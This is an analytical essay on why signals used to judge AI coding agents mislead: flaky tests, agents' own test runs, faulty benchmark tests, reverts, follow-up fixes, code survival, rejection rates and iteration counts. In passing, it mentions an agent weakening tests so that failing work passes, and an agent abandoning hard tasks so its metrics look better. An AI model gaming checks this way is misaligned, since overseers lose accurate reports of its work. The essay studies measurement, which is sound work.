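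Bisection needs a reliable test. Suppose the test fails by chance in 5% of runs on good code, and three of the six commits tested are good. The probability that at least one of those three fails the test is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, and a single false failure sends the search into the wrong half of the commits. The team would then blame a good commit with some confidence. Repeating the test at each step reduces this risk but slows the search.

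The last step is to check whether the test is right. If the developer asked for dates in the form 2026-10-07 and an old test still expects "7 October 2026", the failure results from the request. The agent should perhaps have updated the test or pointed out the conflict, but the code did what the developer wanted. This step is the hardest of the four to automate because it requires someone who knows the intended behaviour.

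### How many charges are false

Atlassian's *Taming Test Flakiness* reports that flaky tests cause about 15% of failures in the backend repository of Jira, its project-tracking software, and have caused as much as 21% of failed builds on the main branch of the Jira frontend.

Suppose a team's agent finishes 2,000 tasks in a quarter, and 200 of them are followed by a failed build. At Atlassian's backend rate of 15%, 30 of the 200 failures are flaky. If another 12% are unrelated to the agent's change, as in Huang and colleagues' sample, that is about 23 more. If the two groups don't overlap, about 53 failures are wrongly counted against the agent and about 147 are real. Tests with wrong expectations would add to the wrongly counted failures. These rates come from other organisations and mostly from code written by people, so the team should measure its own.

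In Ge and Zhang's data, 71% of flaky builds changed their outcome at the first rerun. At that rate, rerunning every red build once would clear about 21 of the 30 flaky failures and leave about 9. This estimate is optimistic because they counted a build as flaky only if its outcome changed.

If a better model cut the real failures by two-thirds in the next quarter, from 147 to 49, there would still be 53 failures wrongly attributed to the agent, because those don't depend on what the agent does.

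| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 147 | 49 |
| False charges | 53 | 53 |
| Recorded failures | 200 | 102 |
| Share that are false | 27% | 52% |

The recorded number has fallen by only 49%, so the team would underestimate the improvement. Most of the remaining "agent failures" would also have nothing to do with the agent. The share of failures wrongly attributed to the agent therefore rises as the agent gets better, even if the test suite is just as flaky as before.

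*Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026), a study of the OpenStack cloud software, cites an older Google finding that flakiness caused 84% of the changes from pass to fail in tests run after submission. That share may be so high because Google's tests before submission had probably already caught most of the real faults. A team whose agent must pass the full suite before it opens a pull request should expect flakiness to cause a larger share of its own failures after a commit.

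*Systemic flakiness* (2025) reports that flaky tests often fail in clusters with a shared cause. A network fault could produce fifteen failed builds in one afternoon and make the agent's results for the month look bad. A few tests may also cause much of the noise. GitHub's *Reducing flaky builds by 18x* (2020) reports that most flaky tests in the company's main codebase had failed fewer than ten times, while 0.4% had failed at least 100 times. Repairing those few is a sensible place to start.

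### What passing tests miss

Reviewers often reject code for reasons unrelated to failed tests. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) categorized why people rejected agents' bug fixes. Failed builds and tests accounted for 21 cases, or 6.9%. The true share could be higher, since reviewers may not always mention a failed build when they have another complaint, but a team that recorded only test failures would have missed most of these rejections.

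METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) directly measured the gap between passing tests and being fit to merge. METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues, written by five models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. They either accepted the patch or requested changes and gave their reasons.

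Maintainers disagree with each other and with their own past decisions, so a rejection doesn't always mean that a patch is bad. To estimate this noise, METR also had maintainers review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. But on average they rated these patches as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many of the disagreements were over finishing touches.

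METR then expressed the agents' results relative to the human ones:

adjusted acceptance rate = share of agent patches accepted ÷ 0.68

A model whose patches pass the tests on 70% of issues and win a maintainer's approval on 34% has an adjusted acceptance rate of 50%. The gap between its test pass rate and its acceptance rate is 36 percentage points before the adjustment and 20 after it. Across the five models, METR found an average gap of 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. Even allowing for the noise, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

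The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as inconsistent about agents' patches as about human ones. They may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would raise the 68% and make the agents look worse. But the gap is large enough that neither problem seems likely to explain all of it. The gap also appeared in all three projects, and the results were similar when METR counted any patch that maintainers rated at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

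The maintainers' reasons matter more for a loss signal than the size of the gap. Some patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke code elsewhere or did not properly fix the issue. Tests could in principle have caught these last two problems, so part of the gap comes from missing tests and part from qualities that tests hardly measure.

The agents had one attempt each and no chance to respond to a review, which a human contributor would normally have. METR therefore does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable patches, and newer models may do better. The maintainers also worked without the projects' automated checks, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

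In METR's August 2025 *Research Update*, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand and judged that none could be merged without changes.

Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so the percentages behind the comparison are very uncertain. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one did not implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four mergeable, compared with the average of 1.3 hours that the original maintainers had spent on the tasks. The agent had done useful work in those cases but left about half an hour more to do. A binary score can't represent this partial progress, whether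 it is zero for "not mergeable" or one for "tests passed".

### The agent's own tests

FeatureArc gives strong evidence against relying on the tests that an agent runs before it stops, as a team without hidden tests might do. Wang and colleagues gave ten coding agents 73 tasks, with 263 stages in total, taken from the histories of real projects. Each task develops one feature over two to ten stages. At each stage, the agent receives a specification, works until it considers the stage finished, and moves on to the next without learning whether the hidden tests passed.

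Agents ended 73.8% of stages with their last test run green. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, against 50.4% of all stages, so a green run is very weak evidence that the work is correct. Of the stages whose last run was red, 45.2% passed the hidden tests. For the agent built on Claude Opus 5.5, which had the best overall results, the pass rates were 68.6% after a green run and 68.1% after a red one.

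A red final test would have flagged 367 of the 2,630 attempts. About 201 of these failed the hidden tests, so precision was 55%, compared with about 50% for picking attempts at random. In total, 1,304 attempts failed the hidden tests, so recall was about 15%.

The agents' tests were least reliable after a failed stage, when a team would need them most. Only 24.5% of green results at that point were followed by a pass on the hidden tests. The agents had usually not noticed the earlier error and were testing new code built on top of it.

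More thorough testing helped only a little. When the agent's checks covered every stated requirement, 54.9% of stages passed, compared with 42.1% when they covered only some. A test can address the right requirement and still expect the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests covered every requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In 34 of them, a specification explicitly stated the behaviour the agent got wrong, and in the other 26 it followed from the specifications or the existing code.

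FeatureArc is a harsh setting because nobody corrects the agent between stages. The agents' tests might be more predictive on small tasks with a developer watching. Language models assigned many of the labels, though a human reviewer agreed with them in about 90% of cases or more. Even with these limitations, a team should not treat an agent passing its own tests as a reason to lower its loss.

### Tests that reject correct work

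Hidden tests have faults too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, the ones that o3, an older OpenAI model, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

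In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests depended on details of one particular solution. For example, one problem from the code-checking tool pylint involves adding support for Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't include. For example, a problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

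The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose because a model had trouble with them, and unfair tests are one cause of such trouble. It corresponds to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500 if all the others are sound. When METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, they found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of 27 issues. That sample is small, and the maintainers could reject a working patch for its style, so the two results differ less than they appear to.

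OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. Reviewers then examined only the flagged tasks. AI agents working with a human researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

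"Broken" here includes tasks whose tests are too lenient. The engineers identified poor test coverage, which lets incomplete fixes pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about an independent audit of the whole set, reports that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable. That range is lower than OpenAI's estimate of about 30%, but it leaves out tasks whose tests are too lenient.

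Developers wrote many of these tests for pull requests, to check one specific change. A team that turns old pull requests into hidden tests for its agent will run into the same problem, and any critic it trains on those tests will learn their errors. The team can reduce the damage by telling the agent every name and error message that the tests rely on, as FeatureArc does. It can also have someone read a sample of the failures each month and report how many were caused by faulty tests.

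### Where tests work best

Tests are cheap, fast and repeatable. The team can run the same suite on the work of two models, or of one model before and after a change to the harness, and compare the results directly. Counts of human interventions don't allow such a clean comparison, because they also depend on how strict the reviewers were at the time.

A test failure is also easier to trace to its cause than most signals. If a sound test passes reliably before the agent's change and fails reliably after it, the change almost certainly caused the failure. Comparisons between agents are less reliable when they work on different projects. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) found gaps of 19 to 26 percentage points between agents in how often their builds succeeded, but some of the difference may come from the projects and tasks people gave them.

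Test failures after a commit are the best signal for unwanted actions that leave the software behaving differently from what somebody has already specified. The agent may break a working feature, hand over code that doesn't compile, or report that it has finished when the requested behaviour is missing. In FeatureArc, 18% of the stages that failed the hidden tests did so because the code and the tests would not compile together, usually after the agent had omitted a required name or used the wrong type. Running the tests exposes these errors, which a developer skimming the agent's summary could easily overlook.

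Test failures are nearly useless for detecting an unrequested refactor that preserves behaviour, or a dangerous command that leaves no trace in the committed code. An agent that can edit tests can also make a failing test pass by weakening it, so the team should score each commit with the test files as they stood before the session, plus any test changes a person has approved.

Test coverage can grow over time. If a customer who puts the day before the month complains that 03/04 was read as 4 March, a developer can add a test that expects 3 April, and every later commit by any agent will have to pass it.

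## Rollbacks, follow-up fixes and surviving code

Rollbacks, follow-up fixes and rewrites happen after people have started using the code, so they can reveal faults that tests and reviewers missed. But people also remove and rewrite working code, and they may take weeks to replace or repair faulty code.

### Five measures of merged code

The revert rate is the share of merged changes that somebody later removes. The follow-up fix rate counts repairs in the same way:

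revert rate = changes reverted within the window ÷ all merged changes

follow-up fix rate = changes repaired within the window ÷ all merged changes

The window is a fixed period after each merge, such as 30 or 90 days.

DORA, a Google research programme on how teams deliver software, counts deployments instead of merges. Its change fail rate is the percentage of deployments that cause failures in production, the version of the software that customers use. In 2024 DORA added a deployment rework rate, the percentage of deployments that were unplanned and made to fix bugs. One deployment may contain changes from several people and agents, so a rise in either rate doesn't identify the agent at fault.

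Churn describes how much people change new code soon after it is written. GitClear, a company that analyses software repositories, counts the share of lines that developers revert or update within two weeks, according to Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?* Kraishan uses a different formula:

churn = 100 × commits to the change's most-edited file in the next 90 days ÷ lines changed

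This formula favours large changes. Claude Code had a median churn of 0.5, compared with 5.3 for people, but its median pull request was about 9.5 times as large (495 changed lines against 52). The files it edited received almost as many follow-up commits as the files people edited, so most of the tenfold gap in churn probably comes from the difference in pull request size.

Code survival is the share of an agent's lines that remain at a stated later point. If that point is the merge, the formula is:

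survival to merge = agent's lines in the final merged change ÷ all lines the agent contributed

For survival after the merge, a team divides the lines still unchanged on a given day by the lines it merged.

These measures can give different results for the same work. Suppose the agent writes 400 lines to fix the invoice dates and print them in a new layout. A reviewer deletes 100 lines before the merge. The team deploys the other 300, some customers get wrong dates, and a developer corrects one line the next day. Two months later, the company adopts a new template library, and a developer replaces another 239 lines that worked well. The agent also writes a 40-line footer that advertises a summer offer. The footer works, but the sales department cancels the offer and a developer reverts the change.

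| Measure | Date change | Footer |
|---|---|---|
| Survival to merge | 75% | 100% |
| Failure in production | Yes | No |
| Follow-up fix | Yes | No |
| Revert | No | Yes |
| Lines unchanged after 90 days | 20% | 0% |

The agent made a mistake only in the date change, but the footer change scores worse on reverts and on survival after 90 days. The production failure and the fix are both correctly linked to the date change. Only survival to merge reflects the 100 lines the reviewer deleted, which could have been an unrequested refactor.

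### Why Codex looks good on reverts and bad on fixes

Codex had fewer reverts than Devin but more verified follow-up fixes, and the two measures also give inconsistent results when agents' code is compared with human code. The two studies behind these results are from September 2026 and used AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub up to 1 August 2025, along with 6,618 by people.

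Kraishan recorded reverts after 6.1% of Codex's merged pull requests and 11.5% of people's. The odds of a revert (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were therefore half as high for Codex as for people, an odds ratio of 0.50. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, however, found that for agents as a group, the odds of a verified fix after a merge were 1.62 times the human odds, and that Codex had the highest rate of the five agents, at 5.5%.

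| | Kraishan | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 2,807, with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks) | 891, with at least 500 stars |
| Codex merges counted | 17,756 | 2,049 |
| Window | 90 days | 30 days |
| Event | A commit to the most-edited file with a revert-style message | A later pull request that repairs the change |
| Comparison with people | All repositories pooled | Within 218 shared repositories |

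Kraishan's revert count can include reverts unrelated to the agent's change. For each merged pull request, Kraishan took the file with the most edits and checked whether any commit that touched it over the next 90 days had a message resembling a revert. If the agent edits the invoice file in March and one colleague reverts another's work there in May, the agent's pull request still counts as reverted. Busy files will produce more of these false matches. The method also misses cases where developers rewrite the agent's code without calling it a revert.

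Codex's low revert rate doesn't seem to come from editing files that rarely change, since its files received about as many later commits as those edited by people. Differences between projects are harder to rule out. Kraishan took the human pull requests from 810 repositories, which also contained 9,750 pull requests by agents. But the revert comparison includes 17,756 pull requests from Codex alone, so at least 8,006 of them (45%) came from other repositories. If developers in those repositories seldom use reverts, Codex would look better than it is.

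Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked whether each later change repaired the earlier one, which lowered the agents' measured fix rate from 22.9% to 4.5%. They considered only later pull requests that AIDev labels as fixes, and ignored files that change in nearly every pull request, such as changelogs.

Two annotators read 50 pairs of pull requests and agreed on 45 about whether the later one fixed a fault in the earlier one. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, labelled the remaining pairs. One of the annotators rechecked 60 of the pairs the model had labelled as fixes and confirmed 54, so the true fix rate may be closer to 4.1%. Kraishan did not check the revert messages in a comparable way, and the drop in the fix rate suggests how much difference such a check could make.

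The comparison with people is probably biased against agents. In the period when both groups could be observed, 74 of 2,012 agent merges (3.7%) had a verified fix, against 95 of 4,063 human merges (2.3%). Comparing agents and people within the same repositories gives an odds ratio of 1.62 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). However, the search could find only fixes that were in the dataset, which contains just a sample of human pull requests. People wrote 89% of the fixes found for human merges, while the original agent wrote about 70% of those found for agent merges, so the study probably missed more of the fixes to human code. Applying the same search rules to both groups, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did, doesn't solve this problem.

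The comparison between Codex's 5.5% and the other agents' rates also isn't limited to repositories they share, and some of the other agents' samples are tiny. Claude Code's 3.2%, the lowest rate, is two merges out of 63.

Codex could have few reverts and many fixes even if both studies measured their outcomes perfectly, because a developer who quickly repairs a fault no longer has a reason to revert the change. Some teams revert a faulty change immediately and investigate later, while others leave it in place and patch it. A team comparing agents would do better to count all changes that developers reverted or repaired because of a defect, since that total depends less on local habits.

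### Recent changes have had less time to fail

A change merged yesterday has had only one day to fail. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues plotted how verified fixes accumulate after a merge. By day 30, the curves reached 4.5% for agents and 2.6% for people. The gap was present from the first day.

These curves show how a team could wrongly conclude that a new model is better than its old one. Suppose the team merged 400 changes from the old model more than 30 days ago and 400 from the new model exactly seven days ago. Changes from both models need fixes at the agents' rate of 4.5% within 30 days, and half of those fixes come in the first week. The old model's changes will have needed 18 fixes within 30 days, and the new model's nine so far (2.25%), so the new model will seem to have halved the fix rate even though the two are equally good. If the team counts only fixes made within seven days of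 each merge, it will find nine for each model.

The team can also combine all 800 changes into one estimate using the Kaplan–Meier method. This method estimates the chance of getting through each period without a fix and multiplies those chances together:

share fixed by day 30 = 1 − (1 − 18/800) × (1 − 9/391) = 4.5%

The team could observe all 800 changes during their first week, when 18 needed fixes. After that, it could observe only the 391 older changes that had not yet needed one, and nine of those needed a fix by day 30. Dividing the 27 fixes by 800 changes would give 3.4%, which is too low. But the Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that the recent changes will go on to fail at the same rate as the older ones, so the team can't use it to detect whether a new model's mistakes take longer to surface.

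A simpler solution is to leave out changes that haven't reached the end of the window. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did this for their main rates, which excluded 67 of their 130 Claude Code merges. With a 90-day window, a team can't calculate its full revert rate for October until late January, and it may have replaced the model by then. Little of what a team can see at merge time predicts which changes will need fixing, although within a repository, changes with more commits needed fixes more often. A seven-day fix rate is probably the best early estimate, as long as the team compares it only with other seven-day rates.

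### How long an agent's lines last

Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, measured code survival after 3, 7 and 21 days for Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules. They checked whether the lines added in the first commit of each pull request were still unchanged in the nearest later commit within each window. Human commits kept all their added lines more often than any agent's commits did, but the differences were small. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) summarises the method and results.

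An all-or-nothing measure penalises long commits. If each line independently has a 1% chance of changing, a 10-line commit has a 90% chance of surviving intact, while a 100-line commit has only a 37% chance. Measuring from the first commit may also count revisions during review against the agent, even if the merged code is stable.

*Will It Survive?* avoids both problems by following individual lines after they are merged. Rahman and colleagues tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 pull requests in 215 AIDev repositories until the end of 2025. Their hazard ratio is the rate at which agents' surviving lines are modified at any given time, divided by the rate for human lines. Within the same repositories, the ratio was 0.83, so agents' lines lasted longer. It was 0.76 for Codex, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code together. Devin's ratio of 0.95 was not clearly different from 1.

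The result depends on giving every pull request equal weight. When every line counted equally instead, the overall difference between agents and people was no longer statistically significant. Rahman and colleagues explain their choice with a hypothetical project of 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and each of the others adds 10 lines that nobody touches. Weighting every line equally gives a modification rate of 91%, compared with 1% when every pull request has equal weight.

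Automatically generated files and third-party code copied into a project can distort survival even more, because developers tend to replace them all at once. About 34% of the human-written lines were in such files, compared with under 4% of the agents' lines. When Rahman and colleagues included these files and counted every line equally, the share of human-written lines modified rose from 30.1% to 50.3%, while the agents' share stayed at about 23%. A team that forgot to exclude these files could easily conclude that its agent writes much more durable code than its developers.

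The length of the window matters too. The hazard ratio was 1.01 in the first 14 days, and the agents' advantage appeared only later, so a two-week churn measure like GitClear's would have shown practically no difference.

In their later paper, Rahman and colleagues analysed the same code in 88 ways, varying choices such as how to track lines and what counts as a modification. The estimates for the four supervised agents nearly always pointed towards longer survival. Devin's result depended on the statistical method. When each line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories showed Devin's lines changing sooner than human ones. But one commit often changes many lines in a project. When Rahman and colleagues allowed for this, only three of the 22 still showed a difference, no more than they got by shuffling the labels at random. Counting a 5,000-line rewrite as 5,000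 separate failures could therefore mislead a team with one large repository.

Even a carefully measured survival rate gives little information about why code changed. In *Will It Survive?*, bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that modified agents' code and 32.5% of those that modified human code. The rest included new features, improvements and adaptations to a changed environment. An agent that works on the most frequently changed part of a product will have a low survival rate even if it makes no mistakes. Survival labels can be collected without anyone reading the code, but training on them would reward a model for writing code that people leave alone, including code that nobody uses.

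Separating bug fixes from other changes helps, but classifying the changes can introduce errors. Xia and Miller's line-by-line study found that agents' lines disappeared at about the same rate as human lines but were more likely to disappear because of a bug fix (hazard ratio 1.49). When Rahman and colleagues applied that study's design to their own data, the result for bug fixes depended on how they classified the commits.

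Keyword rules are especially unreliable. In one version of the earlier analysis, the keyword "auth" matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commit messages. The rules therefore classified 29.7% of the commits that modified agents' code as preventive work, such as testing and security, compared with 3.9% under the correct rules. The later paper compared several classifiers with 618 human labels, measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Language models scored 0.69 to 0.72, about as high as two people compared with each other, while keyword rules scored 0.38.

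### A flat revert rate can mean more reverts

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* describes a company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average active developer went from opening 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that were reverts stayed flat or declined slightly.

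If the share of pull requests that are reverts stays constant as output grows, the number of reverts still rises. At a 2% share, a team of 50 developers would make about 21 reverts a month with the company's early-2025 output and about 44 with its April 2026 output. Customers and on-call engineers have to deal with every failure, however much successful work the team ships.

The company's reverts did increase, though by less than this. The study estimated that, at the April 2026 level of AI use, reverts per developer had grown by a factor of 1.4 and all pull requests per developer by a factor of 1.8. The share of a developer's pull requests that were reverts had therefore fallen by about 22%. A team comparing the quality of two agents should look at this share, but one planning on-call staffing should look at the number of reverts.

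Growth can also make the revert share look lower than it is. Suppose developers revert 2% of changes, always one month after the merge, and the number of merges grows by 10% each month. Dividing this month's reverts by this month's merges gives about 1.8%, because the reverts come from last month's smaller batch. A team can avoid this by linking each revert to the change it removed and counting it in the month of the original merge.

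The link also shows whose work failed. At this company, pull requests labelled as AI-written were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts than comparable pull requests without the label. This figure measures how often AI-labelled pull requests removed earlier work, so it isn't evidence that the AI's own code was better.

People may also have found fewer of the faults. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews increased at the same time and may have partly made up for this. The study treats the flat revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledges that reverts miss many defects and maintenance problems.

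### Rejection before the merge

A team should record rejected pull requests separately from reverts, because the two can move in opposite directions. A stricter reviewer rejects more of the agent's work, so fewer faulty changes reach customers and have to be reverted. If the team adds the two counts together, the total may rise even though neither the agent nor the software has got worse.

Most rejections are also weak evidence against the agent. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected pull requests from AIDev, along with their comments, test results and commit histories. They found a clear failure by the agent in only 126 (35.7%), for example because tests failed or a reviewer said that the change didn't work. Another 110 (31.2%) were rejected because of the project's workflow: somebody had already done the same work,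 the pull request had expired, or it was only a test. The remaining 117 (33.1%) had no visible reason for rejection.

The share of rejected pull requests that were clear failures varies enough between agents that it can change their ranking. In the larger set that Peralta and colleagues sampled, people rejected 46% of Devin's pull requests and 29% of Codex's. Multiplying each agent's rejection rate by its share of clear failures in the sample gives a rough estimate of how often it failed.

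| | Devin | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests rejected | 46% | 29% |
| Rejections with a clear agent failure | 24% | 48% |
| Rejections with no visible reason | 31% | 35% |
| Estimated share of all pull requests with a clear failure | 11% | 14% |
| The same, if every unexplained rejection was a failure | 25% | 24% |

Devin looks much worse than Codex on rejections but slightly better on clear failures. If the agent was at fault in every unexplained case, the two are about equal. The sample contains only 153 rejections for Devin and 113 for Codex, too few to determine which agent is better. The estimates do show that Devin's high rejection rate is a poor reason to prefer Codex.

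In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) sorted 600 rejected pull requests by their main cause. The largest group, 228 (38%), closed without any meaningful human response, and another 142 (23%) duplicated existing work. Failed builds or tests accounted for 99 (17%), and incorrect or incomplete code for 34 more. Together, these two kinds of faulty code account for 22% of the rejections. The share rises to about 40% (133 of 334) without the 228 abandoned cases and the 38 that the researchers could no longer open. Peralta and colleagues, who excluded pull requests without any human comments, attributed 35.7% of rejections to agents, so the 40% is the closer comparison.

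Only 24 of the 600 (4%) were classified as unwanted features, a category that includes changes maintainers considered excessive. One maintainer complained, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". These cases come closest to the unrequested refactor, but they would barely affect an overall rejection rate. A team that wants to reduce them should ask reviewers to choose a reason when closing a pull request, with "not requested" and "duplicate" as separate options.

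Rejection rates also depend on the tasks people assign. Ehsani and colleagues found that, across the five agents, projects merged 84% of documentation changes but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. If a team starts giving its agent fewer documentation tasks and more performance problems, its rejection rate will probably rise, even if the agent hasn't changed.

A merged pull request doesn't always mean the agent succeeded on its own, either. Peralta and colleagues examined 364 merged pull requests. In 28 of them, the agent revised its work after reviewer feedback, and in another 28, reviewers added their own commits. Help was visible in 29 of Copilot's 49 merges but only one of Codex's 167. This may partly reflect stricter projects, since the reviewers often dealt with missing tests or local conventions. A merge rate counts all of these pull requests as full successes.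 Survival to merge would fall whenever a reviewer replaced the agent's lines, but not when the reviewer only added a missing test.

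## Why iteration counts mislead when tasks are hard

A merge rate doesn't show how much work went into each merge, so a team may also want to count the agent's iterations. An iteration is one cycle in which the agent acts, observes the result and acts again. The harness can log iterations on every task without waiting for a reviewer or a customer. But a difficult task takes more iterations even when the agent does nothing unwanted.

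### The case for a low count

Iteration counts can mislead when tasks are hard, even though better agents seem to need fewer iterations. Suppose two agents try to fix the invoice dates. One succeeds at the first attempt, while the other submits five versions before the tests pass. The second agent used more computing time, kept the developer waiting and apparently made four mistakes. From cases like this, a team might conclude that it can improve its agent by lowering the average number of iterations.

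VirtusLab's *ITS (Iterations-to-Success)*, part of a 2026 guide for companies that use AI agents, sets a target of one to three continuous integration (CI) runs per pull request. A CI run is the set of automated builds and tests that starts when somebody pushes a commit. The guide describes an agent that needs four or more runs as "thrashing", or trying variations without clear progress.

This reasoning works if the tasks are about equally hard, every extra iteration corrects a mistake, and the agent keeps going until it succeeds. VirtusLab itself warns of several exceptions. New features usually take more runs than writing tests. An agent that writes a failing test before the fix needs at least two runs by design. Flaky tests add runs too. If correct code fails by chance in one CI run out of five, even a perfect agent averages 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 runs. An average of one may mean only that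 developers give the agent trivial tasks.

A team also has to state what it counts as an iteration. An agent that runs the tests 20 times on its own copy of the code and then pushes one commit triggers one CI run, while an agent that pushes every version triggers 20. Counting turns, tool calls or retries would give three more totals for the same session. CI runs, like post-commit failures, will become rarer if a harness update makes the agent test its work before pushing.

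### A better agent with a worse average

In this invented example, two agents each complete 100 tasks.

| | Easy tasks | Iterations per easy task | Hard tasks | Iterations per hard task | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 | 3 | 20 | 12 | 4.8 |
| Agent B | 40 | 2 | 60 | 10 | 6.8 |

Agent B needs fewer iterations than Agent A on both easy and hard tasks, yet its overall average is about 40% higher. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because 60% of B's tasks are hard, compared with 20% of A's. Developers could easily create such an imbalance by giving their hardest problems to the agent they trust most.

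The team can correct for the imbalance by calculating what each agent would average on the same mix of tasks:

adjusted average = share of easy tasks × average on easy tasks + share of hard tasks × average on hard tasks

With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, A averages 7.5 iterations and B averages 6.0. B also does better on the mix that A actually received, averaging 3.6 iterations to A's 4.8. If one agent needs fewer iterations on both kinds of task, it has the lower average whenever the two are compared on the same mix. If A were better on easy tasks and B on hard ones, the result would depend on the mix, and the team should compare them on the mix it expects in the coming months.

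Now suppose B abandons every hard task after three iterations. Its average falls to (40 × 2 + 60 × 3) ÷ 100 = 2.6, which is within the published target, but 60 of its 100 tasks are unfinished. Leaving out the unfinished tasks lowers the average further, to 2.0. VirtusLab also recommends that teams limit iterations. This is a sensible way to prevent runaway costs, but a team that does it while using the average as its loss signal will record an improvement whenever the agent gives up early.

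### Why failed runs tend to be longer

Studies of real agents can have the same problem. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared successful and failed runs on two versions of the SWE-bench benchmark. For the agents SWE-agent and OpenHands, failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer. They could be longer simply because agents fail more often on hard tasks, which take more steps, so the difference alone doesn't show that a team should stop long runs early.

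Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, tested this explanation with 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each agent's failed runs averaged 14% to 112% longer than its successful ones. But when they compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 63% of these tasks.

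This doesn't prove that extra steps cause success, because the agents that solve a given task tend to be stronger and may also be more thorough in general. Comparing agents on the same task therefore confuses the effect of length with that of ability, just as comparing one agent's runs across tasks confuses it with the effect of difficulty.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared four runs of the same agent on the same task, and did this for eight models. It measured how many tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, each run used. Accuracy rose modestly from the run with the fewest tokens to the run with the second fewest, then levelled off. In the runs that used more tokens, agents more often viewed and edited files they had already viewed or edited. Some extra work therefore seems to help, but only up to a point. Even with the agent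 and task held constant, the cause could run the other way, since an agent that makes an early mistake may use more tokens trying to repair it.

### Search, verification, repetition and broken tools

Extra iterations are easier to judge when the team separates them by purpose.

| What the agent is doing | Evidence in the log | What the team might change |
|---|---|---|
| Productive search | The agent reads new files or tests new explanations | Nothing, unless the cost is too high |
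| Planned verification | The agent runs checks that the team scheduled in advance | The rule for when to stop |
| Repeated failure | The same action fails in the same way, with no relevant change in between | The model or its instructions |
| Recovery from a broken tool | The same tool problem appears in many unrelated sessions | The tool or its description |

Two runs of nearly the same length can contain very different work. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe two agents that used the same harness to attempt a one-line bug in how Django, a web framework, formats decimal numbers. The agent using Claude 4 Sonnet explored the code, reproduced the bug, made a single edit and checked it several times, solving the task in 37 steps. The agent using GPT-4 took 36 steps, introduced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests. Across the 19 agents, those that waited longer before their first edit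 generally solved more tasks. Stronger models may just have this habit, so forcing a weak agent to wait might not help much.

A team may also use iterations for checking. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes a change to an application of about 718,000 lines. Closing a panel in the application used to end the AI request running inside it. The change had to keep the request running so that a user could reopen the panel and continue. No existing test covered the new behaviour, and no person reviewed the code.

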